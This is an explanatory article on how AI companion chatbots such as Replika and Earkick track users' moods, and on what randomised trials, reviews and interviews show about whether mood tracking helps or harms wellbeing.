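# Mood Tracking by AI Companions and Its Effects on Users' Wellbeing

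## What mood tracking is and how a chatbot does it

Mood tracking is the regular recording of a person's mood, by the person or by software. People used paper charts before they had phones, and many people with depression or bipolar disorder track their moods today. Mood tracking has become a routine feature of health software. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier reviews found tracking of mood or behaviour in more than half of mental health apps, and that in one survey 41.6% of people with bipolar disorder used an app to manage their mood or sleep.

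A companion chatbot is a conversational AI built or used for a continuing personal relationship rather than for a task. Some of these chatbots track mood in conversation. They ask users how they feel, estimate their mood from what they write, store the result and bring it up days later. Their makers present this as a way of looking after people, but it could harm them, because paying close attention to one's own mood does not always improve it. No known study has isolated the effect of a companion chatbot's questions about mood. Most of the evidence for benefit or harm therefore comes from related practices, such as the mood charts of psychiatric patients, and may not apply to companion chatbots.

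Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining companion chatbot* that an ordinary assistant's session ends once it has answered the question, while a companion remembers what the user said last week and raises subjects unprompted. California and New York define companions differently in law. California's Senate Bill 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many interactions. Under New York's law, in force since November 2025, a system must retain information from earlier sessions, keep up a dialogue on personal matters, and ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. On a literal reading, a chatbot that never asked such questions could meet California's definition but not New York's.

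### Mood, emotion and wellbeing

People often use "mood" and "emotion" interchangeably, but the designers of a mood tracker have to choose which to record. Apple, which builds a mood log into its phones and watches, tells users that emotions "happen automatically as a response to a personally meaningful experience", as quoted in iDrop News' *Track and Analyze Your Daily State of Mind and Emotions*. Apple describes moods as lasting for a time and not being a reaction to any specific event. Anger at an email is an emotion, for example, while a day of irritability with no obvious cause is a mood. Which one gets recorded depends on how the question is worded. "How are you feeling right now?" mostly captures emotions, and "How have you felt overall today?" comes closer to capturing mood. If a chatbot just asks "How are you?", users can answer with either, and a reply sent five minutes after a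 quarrel may later look like a record of a low day.

Wellbeing is broader than mood. It means how well a person's life goes for them, and it is usually measured by life satisfaction, pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and functioning, such as working, sleeping and keeping up with friends. Someone in mourning can have weeks of low mood without having a problem that a tracker should fix, so a drop in recorded mood does not by itself show a drop in wellbeing. If recorded mood drops soon after a person starts tracking, they may feel worse, or they may have become better at noticing their moods or more candid about reporting them. Researchers call it measurement reactivity when measuring something changes it.

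"Monitoring" is the general term for the different ways of collecting information about a person's mood. In active tracking, people report their own state. In passive tracking, a device records behaviour or body signals, such as steps, phone use or sleep, without asking the person anything. Some systems combine the two, so that a marked change in activity triggers a question. Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) is an intensive form of active tracking in which people answer short questions during daily life, often several times a day. Recording a mood in the moment means people do not have to reconstruct it weeks later, when memory distorts it.

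A chatbot can also send a check-in, a message that asks users how they are, either on a schedule or unprompted. It can also estimate a user's mood from their words, voice or behaviour. This estimate is called an inferred mood.

### One turn of the loop

All mood trackers repeat a cycle in which they prompt the user, store the answer, display the record in some form, and sometimes reply. Apple's log, State of Mind, is a useful baseline because it is close to a paper diary. Two companion products show how far a chatbot can depart from it. Replika, which the company Luka has offered since 2017, is a general companion with an avatar. Earkick is a self-care app whose companion is an AI panda. The account below relies on the makers' own descriptions, which show what they set out to provide but not how it affects users.

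Apple's users get a reminder if they have switched one on, or they open the app on their own. Replika prompts users with messages. According to Replika's *How to set up my app's notifications*, users who turn notifications on receive them throughout the day, some following up on a past conversation and others asking how the user feels. In its App Store text of June 2026, Luka lists "proactive check-ins" among the main features of its biggest update since launch. It promises that Replika will check in "when it matters, not just when you open the app", and users can connect other apps so that the messages come at what the company calls the right moments. Unlike a diary reminder, which is the same every day, a companion's prompt can be about something specific, such as the job interview that the user was dreading on Monday.

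According to Apple's watch guide, State of Mind users turn a dial to show how they feel and can then tap words that describe the feeling and what is affecting them most. The entry takes seconds and then is finished. With a chatbot, users answer in ordinary conversation, which invites more talk. The maker of Gratitude Genie, a journal app with an AI guide, advertises this difference, saying that users share their day "in a conversation, not a form" and that the guide asks follow-up questions.

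A chatbot may be able to estimate a user's mood without asking. Earkick's *Your Free Personal AI Therapist*, a web page from April 2025, offers a three-second check-in and also promises to "auto-detect your mental state". It describes software that uses the user's voice or video and patterns in how they type or move, and that takes sleep and weather into account. Such software can record a mood for someone who has said nothing about how they feel. The estimate may be wrong, but the software would still record and use it.

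The stored record in Apple's log consists of the entries the user made, which they can look through. A companion's record is harder to see. Replika describes a memory in layers, some of it visible in a tab in the app and some in "a deeper system" that draws on patterns across the whole conversation history. Users can view the facts it holds about them and about people in their lives, and Replika's *Profile Information* suggests asking the chatbot "What do you know about me?" to find out more. They can also delete memories, though the company advises doing so only when necessary. According to Replika's *Is the chat history infinite?*, users can scroll back only four months, while the companion keeps what it has learned since the beginning. A problem the user mentioned last year can therefore still affect a reply after they have lost access to that conversation.

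Mood trackers differ in how much they interpret the record they show the user. Apple charts moods and emotions over time alongside sleep, exercise and time in daylight, and leaves the user to decide what the pattern means. Earkick's web page shows percentage scores for mood, mood stability and calmness, together with a "mental readiness score", and the free version includes weekly summaries. Because a percentage has a maximum, a user who scores 60% can wonder why the score isn't higher. Waddle World, an app Meta released in October 2026, free to adults in the Philippines, writes the record for the user. Meta describes it as a "daily journal disguised as a pet" (Moon, 2026, *Meta's Waddle World is a Tamagotchi-like AI pet app*). The user tells a pixel animal about the day and gets back an illustrated diary page in the animal's words (Loupia, 2026, *Meta lance un drôle de Tamagotchi dopé à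 l'IA qui vous écoute*). The software therefore makes at least a first judgement about what kind of day it was, which someone keeping a paper diary would make themselves.

Unlike a diary, a companion replies to what the user records. Replika may respond with sympathy, a question or a suggestion, and the suggestions in Luka's listing include getting back in touch with a friend and taking a walk instead of scrolling through bad news. Earkick offers breathing exercises and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour, and lets users choose between a calm listener and a motivational coach. Mood tracking has included replies before. In three Danish trials that Astill Wright and colleagues reviewed, a nurse read patients' daily entries and contacted them if they showed signs of getting worse. A companion can instead answer every entry,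 at any hour, including on good days.

A diary app repeats the same prompt each time, while a companion draws on the user's last answer for its next question. If a user reports a bad Monday, the companion can ask on Thursday, "Are you feeling any better?" The user might take that as kindness, but they might also have forgotten about Monday.

Replika also occasionally asks users "How does this conversation make you feel?" and lets them answer "better", "the same" or "worse". It tells users that their responses help train its AI. The question is about the conversation rather than the user's life, and its purpose is to improve the product, but it still gives users another occasion to check how they feel.

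### What tracking is supposed to do for people

Mood tracking has three proposed benefits: insight, early warning and earlier help. A person who keeps a record may discover a pattern they would not have worked out from memory, such as low days following short nights. Depression and bipolar disorder tend to return, and someone who knows which signs came before their last episode can watch for them. Astill Wright and colleagues cite evidence that greater awareness of mood changes can improve insight and that spotting early signs can prevent relapse, but they note that it remains unclear whether tracking itself does either. Earlier help depends on somebody acting on the warning. The Danish patients had a nurse for this, but the user of a companion has only the companion unless the product links to other people. Earkick, for example, has a panic button that can alert friends or family.

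Earkick also claims in its App Store text that anxiety falls by "up to 50%" and mood improves by 30% within a few weeks of regular use. These figures are not persuasive evidence that the app works. "Up to 50%" describes the best case. People tend to download such an app during a bad spell, and many bad spells pass regardless of what they do. Those still using it regularly weeks later are likely to be the ones it suits. The listing mentions no comparison with similar people who didn't use the app, so readers can't tell how much of the change the app caused.

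Some people with bipolar disorder told researchers that mood tracking helped them avoid relapse because they were more aware of their mood. Others said it was a burden and made their mood worse by reminding them of their mood problems.

### The argument for harm

The complaint of those patients is the seed of a longer argument, which has four premises:

1. Tracking makes people attend more to their mood.
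2. In some people this attention turns into self-judgement or rumination.
3. A companion's questions and replies strengthen that turn.
4. The result is lasting harm that outweighs the benefits.

Self-judgement here means judging that one's mood falls short of a standard, as when a person feels disappointed at not being happier. Rumination is repeated, passive thinking about one's distress, its causes and its consequences. Unlike problem-solving, it does not lead to a course of action.

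More tracking may not make people pay more attention to their mood, and more attention may not lead to rumination. Passive methods may remind people of their mood less often than questions do. People who are asked the same question every day may also start to give the same answer out of habit, a risk that Astill Wright and colleagues raise as a problem for accuracy. A user who taps "fine" without thinking has recorded bad data, but probably hasn't brooded. When attention does increase, it may be useful. For example, someone who notices three bad nights and goes to bed early has attended to their state without ruminating on it.

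The premise about companions matters because without it the argument applies equally to a paper chart. A chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with another question about it could keep a person dwelling on the feeling. One that suggests a walk could interrupt this, and Luka advertises that kind of reply. Only studies of users can settle which kind they mostly get and how it affects them. The last premise is the hardest to establish. It requires lasting harm, so brief discomfort at a badly timed message would not count, and that harm must be weighed against any insight and early help the same messages provide. The balance could vary, with most people benefiting a little and a minority being harmed a good deal.

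If only some of the premises hold, the practical conclusion changes. If tracking makes some people ruminate but companions' replies tend to calm them, the mood graph is more likely to be causing harm than the chatbot. If the companion makes rumination worse but the effect fades within a day, the remedy might be fewer check-ins rather than none.

### How to read the trials

The best test of whether tracking changes mood is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to track their mood or not, then compare the groups. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, including how bad a spell they were having when they joined. But the trial tests every difference in how the groups are treated, so if the people who track also get calls from a nurse, it measures the combined effect of the tracking and the calls.

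Trials use different questionnaires, and to combine them researchers convert each result into a standardised mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (average in the tracking group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Astill Wright and colleagues pooled two comparisons, with 262 people who had depression, and found a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.25 for depressive symptoms at 12 months. People who tracked their mood had fewer symptoms, by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference would be 2 points, which most researchers would call small.

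A confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. The 95% interval here ran from −0.49, a moderate improvement of about half a standard deviation, to 0.00, which means no effect. If the study were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. A sample of 262 people is too small to give a much narrower interval.

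## Does recording mood change it?

The mental work of answering a question about mood could change the mood, an effect called measurement reactivity. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) describe how people read the question, think about what it means, observe their own state and choose an answer. After a few rounds, people know which questions are coming and may begin to watch their feelings between prompts. If reactivity works this way, more prompts should increase it.

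The effect of the extra attention may depend on how good someone is at lifting a bad mood. People who are good at it can catch a bad mood early, while others may only see it more clearly and start to ruminate. In an earlier study, Lischetzke and Eid found that people who habitually attended to their feelings tended to be in better moods if they were skilled at regulating them, and in worse moods if they were not. Practice at rating feelings on a scale may also make people surer of what they feel, which psychologists call emotional clarity, even if their mood doesn't change.

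The first premise of the argument for harm was that tracking makes people pay more attention to their mood. That is true almost by definition while someone is answering a question about mood, but Ottenstein and colleagues consider it an open question whether the attention lasts until the next prompt. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues, 2023) provides a hint that it sometimes does. The researchers questioned people with suicidal thoughts four times a day for three weeks. Of the 58 who gave feedback afterwards, ten wrote that they had become more attentive to their experiences and emotions. The real number may be higher, because the researchers had only asked whether the study had changed their daily behaviour. Three of the ten said the new awareness had led them to healthier routines.

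### Long trials in people with mood disorders

The longest trials of tracking are in psychiatric patients. Astill Wright and colleagues looked for randomised trials in which people with depression or bipolar disorder rated their symptoms at least once a week for three months or more, while a comparison group did no tracking. They found eight trials with 1,230 participants (803 with bipolar disorder and 427 with depression). In the pooled results below, a negative number means fewer symptoms in the tracking groups.

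| Symptoms | Comparisons | Participants counted | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania, in bipolar disorder, at 6–12 months | 6 | 873 | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.01 |
| Depression, in bipolar disorder, at 6–12 months | 6 | 873 | −0.08 | −0.31 to 0.15 |
| Depression, in people with depression, at 6 months | 2 | 268 | −0.21 | −0.54 to 0.12 |
| Depression, in people with depression, at 12 months | 2 | 262 | −0.25 | −0.49 to 0.00 |

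The review's abstract omits the minus sign from the mania estimate, which puts the estimate outside its own interval. The results section gives the correct figure. The count of 873 exceeds the 803 people in the bipolar trials, probably because one trial tested two programmes against the same comparison group and the review counted that group's members twice.

All four estimates lean slightly towards benefit, but every interval includes zero. The largest average worsening within any interval is 0.15 of a standard deviation, or just over one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 8. If these programmes had made the typical patient much worse, the trials would probably have detected it.

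None of these trials tested tracking alone. The Danish patients also had a nurse who read their entries. LiveWell, an American smartphone programme, and MoodSwings, a website for people in Australia and the United States, added coaching, teaching about the illness and plans for handling early warning signs. In the depression trials, a website called eCare for Moods gave patients a care manager to write to, cognitive behavioural therapy modules and an online discussion group. Another programme phoned patients every week with automated questions and gave them advice suited to their symptoms. Astill Wright and colleagues found no trial that compared simple tracking with no tracking, and they had to exclude many trials because the comparison group also tracked its mood.

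These additions make the averages hard to interpret because the trials had conflicting results. In bipolar disorder, patients using LiveWell or MoodSwings had less depression than their comparison groups, while patients in two of the Danish trials tended to have more. The estimate of −0.08 averages both kinds of result. The reviewers' measure of disagreement between trials, I², was 63% for this outcome, so chance accounts for only about a third of the variation. Coaching may have helped in some trials and tracking may have done slight harm in others, or tracking may have had no effect in any of them.

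The estimates for depression come from two trials, both favourable. In the trial of automated calls, symptoms at six months had improved by 2.5 points on a 27-point questionnaire. Patients using eCare for Moods had fewer symptoms after two years, and one extra patient benefited for every eight who received the programme. A third trial, from Denmark, found no change in depressive symptoms, but the reviewers could not get the data to include it. Including it would probably have moved the average closer to zero. The reviewers also saw a high risk in both favourable trials that knowing who was in which group had influenced the symptom ratings.

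In their abstract, Astill Wright and colleagues write that ambulatory assessment, their term for digital recording in daily life, does not significantly affect mood and may be an appropriate outcome measure for research. But in the discussion, they call active tracking unsuitable as a trial's primary outcome because patients interpret and use their records in such varied ways. The second conclusion is safer. None of the eight trials used EMA, so the review has no evidence on how answering several questions a day affects people.

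### The MONARCA trials

Two of the Danish trials come closest to showing harm. Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues (2015) reported the first, MONARCA I, in *Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones*. They randomly assigned 78 patients with bipolar disorder to two groups for six months. One group recorded mood, sleep, medication, irritability, stress and several other things on a smartphone every day and had support from a nurse. The other group got a smartphone for ordinary use, so that having the phone could not explain a difference between the groups. Patients could join only if they scored 17 or less on both the Hamilton scale for depression and the Young scale for mania, which kept out people in a severe episode.

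The groups did not differ significantly in depression or mania. Depressive symptoms tended to persist in the tracking group, with an estimated difference between the groups of 2.02 points on the Hamilton scale (95% interval −0.13 to 4.17). If tracking had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 7 out of 100 trials. When Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues divided the patients by their mix of depressive and manic symptoms, they found significantly more depression and less mania in the tracking group. They concluded that self-monitoring, though appealing, needed critical examination before clinics adopted it.

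Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues then ran a larger and longer trial, reported in *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (2019). They assigned 129 patients to a new version of the system or to standard treatment for nine months. The difference in depression shrank to 0.61 points (−0.77 to 2.00), and the difference in mania was −0.25 points (−1.1 to 0.59). The interval for depression ends just below the 2.02 points found in the first trial, so the second trial gives little support for an effect that large, though a smaller one remains possible.

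In MONARCA II, patients in the tracking group also had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones, the same pattern as in the first trial's subgroups. But they reported better quality of life and less stress.

The pattern of more depression and less mania has several possible explanations. Daily questions may have made patients dwell on low moods. Patients who tracked their mood may have recognised and reported more of their depressive episodes than others did. Or the nurse may have spotted mania early and prompted treatment that brought mood down. Neither trial can separate these explanations, because every patient in the tracking group had both the questions and the nurse. The pattern appeared twice, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both times it came from secondary analyses, and dividing data in many ways will produce some differences by chance.

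The better quality of life is some evidence against harm, since people whom tracking had made miserable would not be expected to report it. But this evidence is weaker than it looks. Unlike the clinicians who rated depression and mania, the patients who rated their own quality of life knew which group they were in, and they may have been responding to a nurse's interest in them.

A third Danish trial followed 98 patients after they left hospital and found no reduction in depression or mania. By the reviewers' count, it lost 53% of the comparison group but only 22% of the tracking group, so its result is weak evidence.

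In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* (2026), the Copenhagen researchers Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues tested the additions themselves. They assigned 201 patients to three groups for six months. One group only recorded their mood every day, a second also received elements of cognitive behavioural therapy on the phone, and a third received both of these plus feedback from clinicians. The main outcome was mood instability, or how much mood varied from day to day. The estimated difference between groups was 0, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.16, and the groups also did not differ in depression, mania, stress or quality of life.

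This eases one worry about the earlier trials. If the nurse's help had been hiding harm from tracking, patients who tracked without that help should have done worse than patients who had it, and they did not. But all the patients had been ill for more than two years and were in specialist care, which may have given the monitoring-only group much of the help the app left out. The trial also cannot show whether tracking itself helped or harmed patients, because all three groups did it.

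### Shorter studies with more questions

The MoodMonitor trial had a design that the others lack. Van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)*, planned to assign 160 adults with mild to moderate depressive symptoms to three groups for 12 weeks. One group would rate their mood on a phone every day, and another would rate how energetic they felt. All three groups would complete a depression questionnaire at the start and after six and twelve weeks, and the third group would do nothing else. The trial included no nurse or therapy. The app prompted participants at random times between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., three times a day in the first and last weeks and once a day otherwise, and they could see their answers on a graph.

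If the group that rated their energy changed as much as the group that rated their mood, the cause would more likely be the daily interruption, or self-observation in general, than the question about mood. Van Ballegooijen and colleagues expected a small, short-lived benefit, partly because of a trial by Kramer and colleagues. In that trial, patients taking medication for depression answered more than ten questions ten times a day for two five-day periods. Their depressive symptoms improved after seven weeks, but the benefit had gone by six months. Van Ballegooijen and colleagues also wrote that if daily questions made people worse, using them as a research tool might be unethical.

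Data collection was due to end in November 2016, but no published results appear to exist. The trial may have found no effect or failed to recruit enough people, so the lack of results is not evidence for either side. Its protocol is still useful for judging the other results, because its designers regarded any effect smaller than 0.25 of a standard deviation as too small to matter clinically. The most favourable estimate in the 2026 meta-analysis, −0.25, just meets that threshold, and the other three estimates show smaller effects. As recently as July 2026, *Identifying Symptom Dynamics and Profiles of Subgroups at Risk for Major Depression*, a Korean study using EMA, still described research on whether self-monitoring itself improves depressive symptoms as limited.

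One randomised trial compared frequent questions with none, although it added feedback. *An evaluation of the efficacy of two add-on ecological momentary intervention modules* describes 161 outpatients who were starting treatment for depression. Two groups answered questions five times a day for 28 days, too short a period for the trial to be included in the 2026 meta-analysis. Each week, one group received feedback on its pleasant feelings and activities, and the other on its unpleasant feelings and patterns of thinking. A third group had only the usual treatment. Neither tracking group improved significantly more or faster than the third, although 86% of those who finished would recommend the programme. The trial is better evidence against a benefit than against harm, and it shows that people can like a tracker that doesn't measurably improve their symptoms.

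Ottenstein and colleagues directly tested the effect of asking more often. They randomly assigned 313 students in Germany, not selected for any illness, to three or nine prompts a day for a week. Both groups rated their mood at every prompt, and three times a day they also rated how easy it had been to judge their mood and how certain they were of the answer. The students completed 8,778 questionnaires.

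Emotional clarity rose by 0.05 points a day on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 points over the week. This change was slight, since the day of the study accounted for only about 1% of the variation in clarity. Mood did not change on average, with an estimated trend of 0.01 points a day (interval −0.01 to 0.03). Nine prompts had no more effect than three on either measure. The researchers had also predicted that mood would improve in students who were good at regulating it and worsen in the others, but that did not happen.

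The rise in clarity could mean that practice makes people surer of what they feel, or that the students got used to the scale. Because every group received prompts, the study cannot show the effect of three prompts compared with none. Studies that look for a trend over time can also miss reactivity. If the first day's questions lowered everyone's mood a little and it stayed there, the trend would be flat.

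Most earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues reviewed found no change in pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Eisele and colleagues, however, compared three, six and nine prompts a day and saw pleasant feelings decline over the study, regardless of how often they asked. Conner and Reid found that the effect of frequency depended on personality. People low in depression or neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions easily, became happier when they answered many prompts, while people high in either became happier when they answered few. If other researchers could reproduce this result, it would be a reason for a chatbot to ask users high in depression or neuroticism about their mood less often.

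*Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* tested whether the type of question affects mood. For seven days, each participant reported only positive emotions, only negative emotions or neutral internal states. No group showed a systematic rise or fall in what it reported. If attending to unpleasant feelings made them stronger, the group that reported only negative emotions should have felt steadily worse. The result differs from Conner and Reid's finding that happiness changes during such a study.

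*The Clinical Impacts of Mobile Mood-Monitoring in Young People*, which followed 47 young people with mental health problems, found a more hopeful result. When they rated a negative mood twice, their rating fell on average from 2.97 to 2.32. After the researchers removed entries that might have been the app's default values, it fell from 3.42 to 2.95. Recording a feeling may have helped it pass, but strong feelings also tend to fade on their own, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects.

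### Questions about suicidal thoughts

Suicidal thinking is the state people would most fear making worse by asking about it. A 2018 meta-analysis of 13 studies found no significant negative outcomes from assessing people's suicidal thoughts. This contradicts a common belief among medical ethics committee members, 65% of whom said in a 2009 survey cited by Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues that taking part in suicide research would be detrimental to patients. However, most of the research in the meta-analysis involved far fewer questions than EMA does, and it could not settle the effect of asking several times a day.

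Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Miss the Moment*, reviewed 23 studies that used EMA to ask about suicidal thoughts, and found no evidence that mood or suicidal thoughts systematically worsened. In one week-long study, people who had attempted suicide reported fewer pleasant feelings as the days passed, but those with a recent attempt also reported less hopelessness. The most informative study compared two groups over 14 days. One group answered questions that included suicidal thoughts, and the other answered questions about other negative experiences. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide attempts. This was true for people with and without borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable emotions and relationships.

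Both groups answered frequent questions, so that comparison isolates the effect of asking about suicide but not the effect of frequent questioning in general. Kivelä and colleagues call their conclusions "tentative at best" because few studies had tested for reactivity and most had no comparison group. However, Ottenstein and colleagues list a study of teenagers by Czyz and colleagues among those in which suicidality increased with repeated measurement, so findings in adults may not hold for adolescents.

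In a 2023 study that was longer than most, Kivelä and colleagues recruited 82 adults in the Netherlands who had active suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide in the past year. Over 21 days, participants received 81 scheduled sets of up to 40 questions and answered 78% of them on average. Their ratings of pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and suicidal thoughts showed no trend. Among those who completed a separate questionnaire both before and after, scores for suicidal thoughts fell slightly, from 16.40 to 15.05 points. Some participants nevertheless said afterwards that the questions had worsened their mood.

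There was no comparison group, so the fall is not evidence that being asked helped. The flat trend may also be misleading, because the response rate fell from 91% on the first day to 68% on the last. If people skipped the questions when they felt worst, the ratings would overstate how well they felt.

The researchers also took precautions. Before the questions began, each participant worked out a safety plan with a researcher, listing ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. Participants' doctors knew about the study. Staff told participants that they would not read answers as they came in, but they phoned anyone who had not answered for three days. The findings suggest that, with these precautions, adults can answer frequent questions about suicide without getting systematically worse. This gives developers of AI companions some reason not to avoid the subject for fear of planting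 the idea. The findings do not show that a chatbot would respond well, because participants in these studies received no replies to their answers.

### From study participants to chatbot users

The students are the closest match for an adult without a mood disorder. Their results suggest that rating one's mood a few times a day for a week does not change it much on average. Researchers have tested frequencies similar to those of a companion that checks in a handful of times a day. But most of the students were women in their twenties, they took part between semesters, and they knew that the questions would stop. Ottenstein and colleagues suggest that a person's skill at regulating mood may matter only in times of stress or hardship. Someone who installs a companion after a divorce and talks to it for a year is in a different position from these students. Some trials did last six months or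 more, but their participants were patients, most of whom also had a clinician.

The questions also differ in form. Everyone in an EMA study gets the same question with a scale, and the exchange ends once they tap an answer. A companion's follow-up question can remind the user of an earlier low day and suggest an answer. Ottenstein and colleagues cite seven factors, listed by Barta and colleagues, that might explain why measurement changes some things and not others. One is explicit feedback. Most of the EMA studies gave participants no feedback until the end, if at all, whereas a companion gives it after every message. The EMA studies' reassuring results therefore apply more to a mood log like Apple's than to a conversation.

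When software infers mood without asking, measuring it should not draw users' attention to their mood until the chatbot mentions its estimate or displays it as a score. None of the eight trials in the 2026 meta-analysis tested this. Only the Danish trials collected data passively, and their patients also answered questions about their mood every day.

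## Who is made worse when the average does not move

A trial can find no average effect even though some of its participants got worse. Suppose that tracking lowers wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations in 10% of users and raises it by about 0.056 in the other 90%:

(0.10 × −0.5) + (0.90 × 0.056) ≈ 0

Suppose the average score on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 8 points stays the same, but one user in ten loses 4 points and the other nine gain less than half a point each. Only the user who lost 4 points would probably notice a change. If the harm were unrelated to how well people were at the start, the standard deviation in the tracking group would rise by only about 1.4%, far too little for a trial of a few hundred people to detect.

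The trials in patients do not rule out harm of this kind. Their pooled result for depression in bipolar disorder was compatible with an average worsening of up to 0.15 standard deviations, which is what would result if 30% of patients got worse by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed. This shows only that the trials could have missed such harm. Evidence that it happened has to come from individual patients' outcomes.

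### Counting adverse events

Researchers record harm to individuals as adverse events, which are unwanted changes in health during a study, whether or not the study caused them. In *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025) looked for these events in randomised and non-randomised tracking studies that lasted at least three months and involved people with depression or bipolar disorder. They found 77 studies with 16,165 participants, but only 15 reported any adverse events. Two psychiatrists judged which events might be related to tracking, and the researchers pooled the types that appeared in at least three studies.

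| Event | Pooled rate | 95% interval | Estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any event | 4.2% | 2.8% to 5.6% | 19 |
| Finding tracking too burdensome or stressful | 4% | 2% to 7% | 8 |
| Feeling that one's mood had worsened | 2% | 1% to 2% | 4 |
| Self-harm | 5% | −2% to 10% | 4 |
| Hospitalisation | 6% | 4% to 9% | 3 |

The reviewers consider the 2% figure for worsened mood the most robust because the four studies behind it had very similar results, but none of those studies was randomised. The figure for self-harm is close to useless because its interval includes negative rates, which are impossible, and the results of the four studies varied so much that their average describes none of them well.

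These rates do not show that tracking caused the events, because there is no comparison group. People with mood disorders also harm themselves and go into hospital without tracking their moods. The reviewers left relapses out of the pooled figures because between 40% and 60% of participants relapsed, which seemed too many to attribute to tracking. The smaller rates call for the same caution. A hospitalisation rate of 6% would be alarming if the rate among similar patients who did not track were 2%, but reassuring if it were 10%.

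The review also reports no significant association between tracking and hospitalisation, but a rate from a single group cannot show whether one exists. The P value given for this result, 0.26, matches the one from the test of whether the three studies agreed with each other.

In one analysis with comparison groups, Astill Wright and colleagues pooled three randomised trials and found that the odds of reporting burden or stress were 3.38 times as high among people who tracked their mood. The interval ran from 0.61 to 18.80, so the true odds could be about 40% lower or nearly 19 times as high. Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because people who don't track their mood can't report tracking as a burden.

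The real rates could be higher than the table suggests because adverse events may be under-reported. Only two of the 77 studies stated that no adverse events had occurred, and only three used a validated questionnaire to look for them. The 15 studies that reported events did so by counting dropouts, which misses anyone who felt worse but stayed in the study. But researchers may also be more likely to report on adverse events when some have occurred, which would inflate the rates, and the reviewers found signs of this bias. The true rate could therefore be above or below 2%.

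### What users describe

Interviews can show how tracking makes a person feel worse, but not how often it does. Astill Wright, Majid and colleagues, a research group based in Nottingham, published two reviews of such interviews in 2025. *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder* covered 20 studies with 2,365 participants. *The user experience of ambulatory assessment and mood monitoring in depression* covered 14 studies with 457 participants.

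In seven of the bipolar studies, participants said that tracking had worsened their mood or anxiety. In all 11 depression studies that explored negative effects, some participants found that tracking confronted them with low mood or anxiety. These figures count studies, not people, and a few unhappy participants can be enough for a study to be counted. In six of the depression studies, participants were also asked about a tracker they had not used, so some complaints are fears about what might happen.

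Repeatedly entering a low mood distressed some people. In one study of patients who charted their bipolar disorder, six of the 14 said that facing their limitations made them feel worse. One participant said of depression, "By knowing about it and listening to it, it only feels worse." Others with bipolar disorder found that daily tracking became compulsive and hard to stop. Some people with depression reported obsessing over their data, and two studies described worry or rumination about low mood after tracking.

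The feedback itself distressed some people. One person with depression described completing a questionnaire in a fairly good mood, then getting a result that rated their mood much worse. "This would make me doubt my ability to assess my inner state," they said, and the doubt lowered their mood. An inaccurate score could do this as easily as an accurate one, which is a concern for any companion that shows users an estimate of their mood. Other people felt foreboding when software warned them that their mood might dip, and feared that the warning would cause the dip.

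Even so, many participants in both reviews valued tracking. They learned what tended to set off a bad spell, and some then slept more regularly, adjusted their medication with a doctor or turned to a crisis plan. In one study of bipolar disorder, more than half of the participants changed their behaviour, mostly by exercising more. Some felt tracking gave them more control over their illness. One person with depression said that recording a low mood helped them accept a bad day instead of worrying about it.

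The same low entry can therefore upset one person and reassure another. Patients' reactions to the bipolar chart seemed to depend on how they usually coped with difficulties. Participants also thought that tracking could overwhelm someone still coming to terms with a recent diagnosis.

The depression review suggests that the distress is probably temporary, since studies that measured symptoms have found no lasting worsening. But an unchanged average does not rule out lasting distress in some people. The bipolar review is more careful, noting that the trials may have been too small to detect harm to a minority. In the interviews, some people said that tracking made them feel worse, but it remains unclear how many people this affects or how long it lasts.

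### Choice and screening

In June 2026 the Nottingham group published *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Rawsthorne et al., 2026), based on seven of its reviews, which together covered 111 studies and 19,945 participants. The group graded the evidence for each recommendation from very low to high.

They recommend that users choose what they record, how often they record it, which notifications they get and what feedback they see, and grade the evidence for this as high. They give the same grade to designing feedback with users, some of whom had found an app's messages patronising. They also recommend that developers screen for harms such as worsened mood, stress and rumination, and keep monitoring for them, though they grade the evidence for this as moderate. The group's ideal tracker would collect most of its data passively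 and give occasional, clear feedback when a user's mood was deteriorating. It could then remind users of steps they had chosen in advance.

The high grade for choice reflects convincing evidence from the interviews that users want it, but the synthesis suggests only that choice might reduce harm. Choice would probably help someone who finds five prompts a day a burden, but someone who checks their mood compulsively might choose ten. Screening matters more for that person, and it has to continue after they start tracking because the problem may take weeks to develop.

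Screening also has to reach people who stop using the tracker. Across the studies, 28% of participants dropped out, and adverse effects are one possible reason, according to the synthesis.

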